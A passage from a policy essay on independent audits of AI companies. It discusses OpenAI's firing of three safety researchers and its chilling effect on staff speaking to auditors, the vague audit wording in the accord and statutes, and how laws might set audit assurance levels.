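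OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. They also said the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the statement in full. OpenAI has not published the details. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), another NPR story, reports that none of the three responded to interview requests.

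Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff know that colleagues who dealt with evaluators lost their jobs, but not exactly which act was the offence, so some will probably tell an auditor less than the rules allow. In the earlier example, 20 employees knew about a hidden training run and each had a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, which left about a 12 per cent chance that nobody would. If fear cut each person's chance to 3 per cent, the chance that nobody would report it would rise to about 54 per cent.

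Companies need to protect secrets from evaluators who may work for a rival next year. Reuters reports that the negotiators have discussed having company employees observe embedded teams. That might prevent leaks, but an engineer is unlikely to criticise her manager in front of a colleague. A written list of what staff may share, agreed before the audit starts, would protect both sides better. The auditor could then record "staff can speak freely" as an assumption and state who chose the interviewees and who else was in the room. She could reopen her conclusion if the company dismissed someone for talking to her.

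### Legal duties and voluntary promises to audit

Illinois' SB 315, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the White House accord of September 2026 all call for outside scrutiny of AI companies. The accord's phrase "an independent external auditor or evaluator" does not specify how long the assessment must last or how much the outsider must be shown.

In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, which it described as agreeing to independent assessments of its safety controls. That is a fair reading of the accord's wording, but a company that commissioned only a three-week API test could claim to have kept the same promise.

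Suppose a law requires a yearly independent audit but doesn't say how deep it must go. One company pays $400,000 for three weeks of tests and a signed letter, while its rival pays $1.5 million for six months of checking logs and interviewing staff. Both have obeyed the law and may advertise an independent audit. The rival has spent an extra $1.1 million on assurance that its customers can't see, so its finance director will probably ask why next year's audit can't be cheaper. A regulator would also find it hard to object to a shallow audit, because the law sets no depth to compare it with.

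There are serious arguments for not specifying an assurance level in a statute. The AAL descriptions are preliminary sketches, and AAL-2 calls for accredited auditors although no established system exists to accredit them. If a legislature required AAL-3 today, nobody could deliver it, so auditors would either refuse the work or do a weaker audit and still call it AAL-3. Methods also change faster than laws. A statute written in 2025 might have required tests of chatbots but not of agents that run for days inside the company.

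The right level also differs between claims. Checking whether a company has published a safety policy takes an afternoon, so paying for months of work would be wasteful. Checking whether the company has an undisclosed model may require compute accounting. A single level for a whole statute would be too high for the first claim or too low for the second.

These objections count against setting a minimum level in the statute, but not against making auditors state what they did. A law could require every report to say what access the auditor had, how much time the audit took, who paid for it and which assumptions were left unchecked. It could let a regulator set the minimum level for each type of claim. Similarly, the EU put the requirement of reasonable assurance for audits of online platforms in a delegated regulation, which the Commission can amend more easily than the Digital Services Act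 itself. An AI regulator could start by requiring AAL-1 for most claims, and require AAL-2 for internal models and release decisions once it had accredited enough auditors.
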